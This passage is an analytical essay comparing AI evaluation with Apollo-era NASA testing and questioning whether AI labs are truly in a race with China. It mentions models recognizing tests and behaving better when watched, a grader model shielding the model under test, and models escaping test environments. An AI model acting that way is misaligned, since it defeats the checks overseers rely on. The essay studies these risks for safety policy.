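*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

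Most of the danger falls on others, so labs have reason to give it too little weight. In Gan's model, each of the three labs takes into account only a third of the danger its own research adds. If each had to take all of it into account while still competing for the prize, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Even then, they would be considering only the losses to the three labs, not those to the public.

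Liability law is one way to make companies take more account of the harm they could cause. Amodei wants AI legislation to keep companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. He is right about the worst cases, since no company could pay for damage far greater than its own worth, and the courts might not survive to enforce a judgment.

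These differences are not an argument against change boards or readiness reviews, but they do affect who should sign off. Paine could approve Apollo 8 after telephoning its commander. A lab's chief executive has no one to ask who can accept the risk for everyone else, which is a good reason to give a public body part of the decision.

### Tests that miss the real world

NASA's engineers could specify what a valve had to do, at what temperature and for how long, and then test it under harsher conditions than it would face in use. Nobody writes a full specification for a trained model. Developers give it examples and rewards, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted.

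If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most 1 percent, but only in situations like the ones tested. Suppose that 2 percent of real use involves situations the testers left out, and that the model misbehaves in half of them. Its overall failure rate is then 1 percent, despite its perfect test record. At that rate, an AI agent doing 100 tasks a day would misbehave about once a day.

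Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

NASA had the same trouble with the Saturn V's fuel lines and its small samples of cabin material, both of which did well in tests that left out something important. Kroll and colleagues conclude that AI isn't too new for old safety lessons to apply, and the record supports this.

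The comparison still fails in one respect. A fuel line behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching, but a model may be able to tell that it is in a test and behave better there than it would in use. More trials would not solve this problem, because three thousand clean results would rule out a failure rate above 0.1 percent only in tests that the model recognizes, not when it thinks the work is real. Testers can make their tests harder to recognize or study what happens inside the model, but NASA had no experience with either.

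### Models that help to test themselves

Unlike a rocket, an AI model can work on the tools used to test it, as Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 do. Labs will be more tempted to allow this as models get better at programming and schedules get shorter.

If a model grades the 300 trials and misses nine out of ten failures, either because it shares the blind spots of the model under test or because it is protecting that model, 300 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. A lab that trusts the grader will report that they rule out rates above 1 percent.

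Apollo had conflicts of interest like this one, since North American tested the spacecraft it built. NASA responded by having its own experts inspect the work again. A lab can do the same by having people or a different model do the checking.

Both remedies have limits. People are slow and may not understand everything a stronger model has written. A different model helps only if its faults are different, and labs that train on similar data may produce models that miss the same things. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic has described "trusted models", which developers could rely on not to undermine the safety work they take part in, but as of April 2026 the idea was still hypothetical.

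AI models also help build their successors, so an undetected fault in one generation could affect both the training and the testing of the next. In Apollo, a bad rocket stage was a problem for one flight and played no part in designing later rockets.

### Learning from disasters

Kroll and colleagues quote a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". Precautions often follow disasters, and NASA fixed the Apollo cabin only after three men had died in it. NASA could learn this way because the damage was limited. The program had other spacecraft, and people were still there to find out what had gone wrong.

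If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, they might not get a second try. Roussel and colleagues single out this risk because it is both global and irreversible. Suppose each of the next six generations of models carried a 5 percent chance of such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 percent, and nobody could use the first one to make later generations safer. The 5 percent is invented, but the reasoning holds for any figure.

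*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* reports that some industry leaders talk of needing an "AI Chernobyl" to get proper regulation. They are hoping for an accident large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, though they can't control how large it would be.

The more encouraging view is that smaller accidents will come first. NASA learned a great deal from the uncrewed Apollo 6 flight and from the cabins it burned on purpose, without losing anyone. Labs can similarly study deliberately flawed models in sealed environments, and they already have the hacks of July 2026 to learn from.

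Studying minor incidents in weaker models is probably the best substitute for learning from disasters, but it can fail in two ways. Managers may read a harmless incident as evidence of safety, as shuttle managers did with eroded seals and falling foam. Weaker models may also fail differently from stronger ones. Testing a model that can't escape its test environment provides no evidence about whether a lab could stop one that can.

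### Are they really in a race?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the labs are in a race and would lose by slowing down. People have been wrong about this before, with serious consequences.

Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had decided against a large program by June 1942. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 American intelligence agencies counted four, while the United States had about 40 Atlas and Titan missiles in service.

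Apollo began with a milder version of the same mistake, since the Soviets had not committed to a Moon landing when Kennedy set out to beat them to it. They did enter the race later, so his mistake was mostly one of timing. The Manhattan Project also shows that a project can continue after the original reason for it is gone. By the time evidence arrived that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, thousands of people had built their working lives around making one.

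American companies often name China as the rival they must beat to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls this a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Kyle Chan said in written testimony for a House hearing that some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about several other races, including one to make models more efficient. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies promote the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The companies have an obvious interest in this story because it is a strong argument against regulating them.

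However, ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that some Chinese researchers are pursuing machines that improve themselves until they reach human-level intelligence, though with a different theory of how to get there. Alibaba's chief executive has also announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Most likely, some groups in China are racing to build these systems, but the country has not organized itself around winning. That could change quickly, and the belief that America is racing might cause the change.

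Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the more basic objection that people may be racing even though going faster wouldn't benefit them. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A rival city's hurry is a poor reason to open the gates. The distinction between racing and benefiting from speed matters because companies use the race to excuse the danger they impose on others and to explain why they don't try harder to get everyone to slow down.

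The benefit of moving fast depends on what would happen if one side stopped. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm appears in every option and cancels out, so even an enormous danger doesn't make waiting more attractive.

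The algebra is correct, but it assumes that waiting leaves the danger unchanged. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to maximize safety. If the states are close together and consider a catastrophe little worse than an ordinary defeat, they race. If they consider it much worse, each would rather pause as long as the other does, so they need to trust each other. If they consider it bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance that the other will.

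*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that a careful country or company should race in order to make AI safe first. Racing gives safety researchers less time with each new level of capability, so the careful winner knows less about how to control what it has built.

Being first may also be worth less than the labs suppose. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experience. But the labs must pay for their chips and could lose customers, and they can see one another releasing new models. Their race with one another is much better documented than any race with China.

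The race with China and the race among American labs call for different remedies. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. If that is right, fear of China is a weak reason for any American lab to skip a test, and most of the remaining pressure comes from companies that a single American law could cover.
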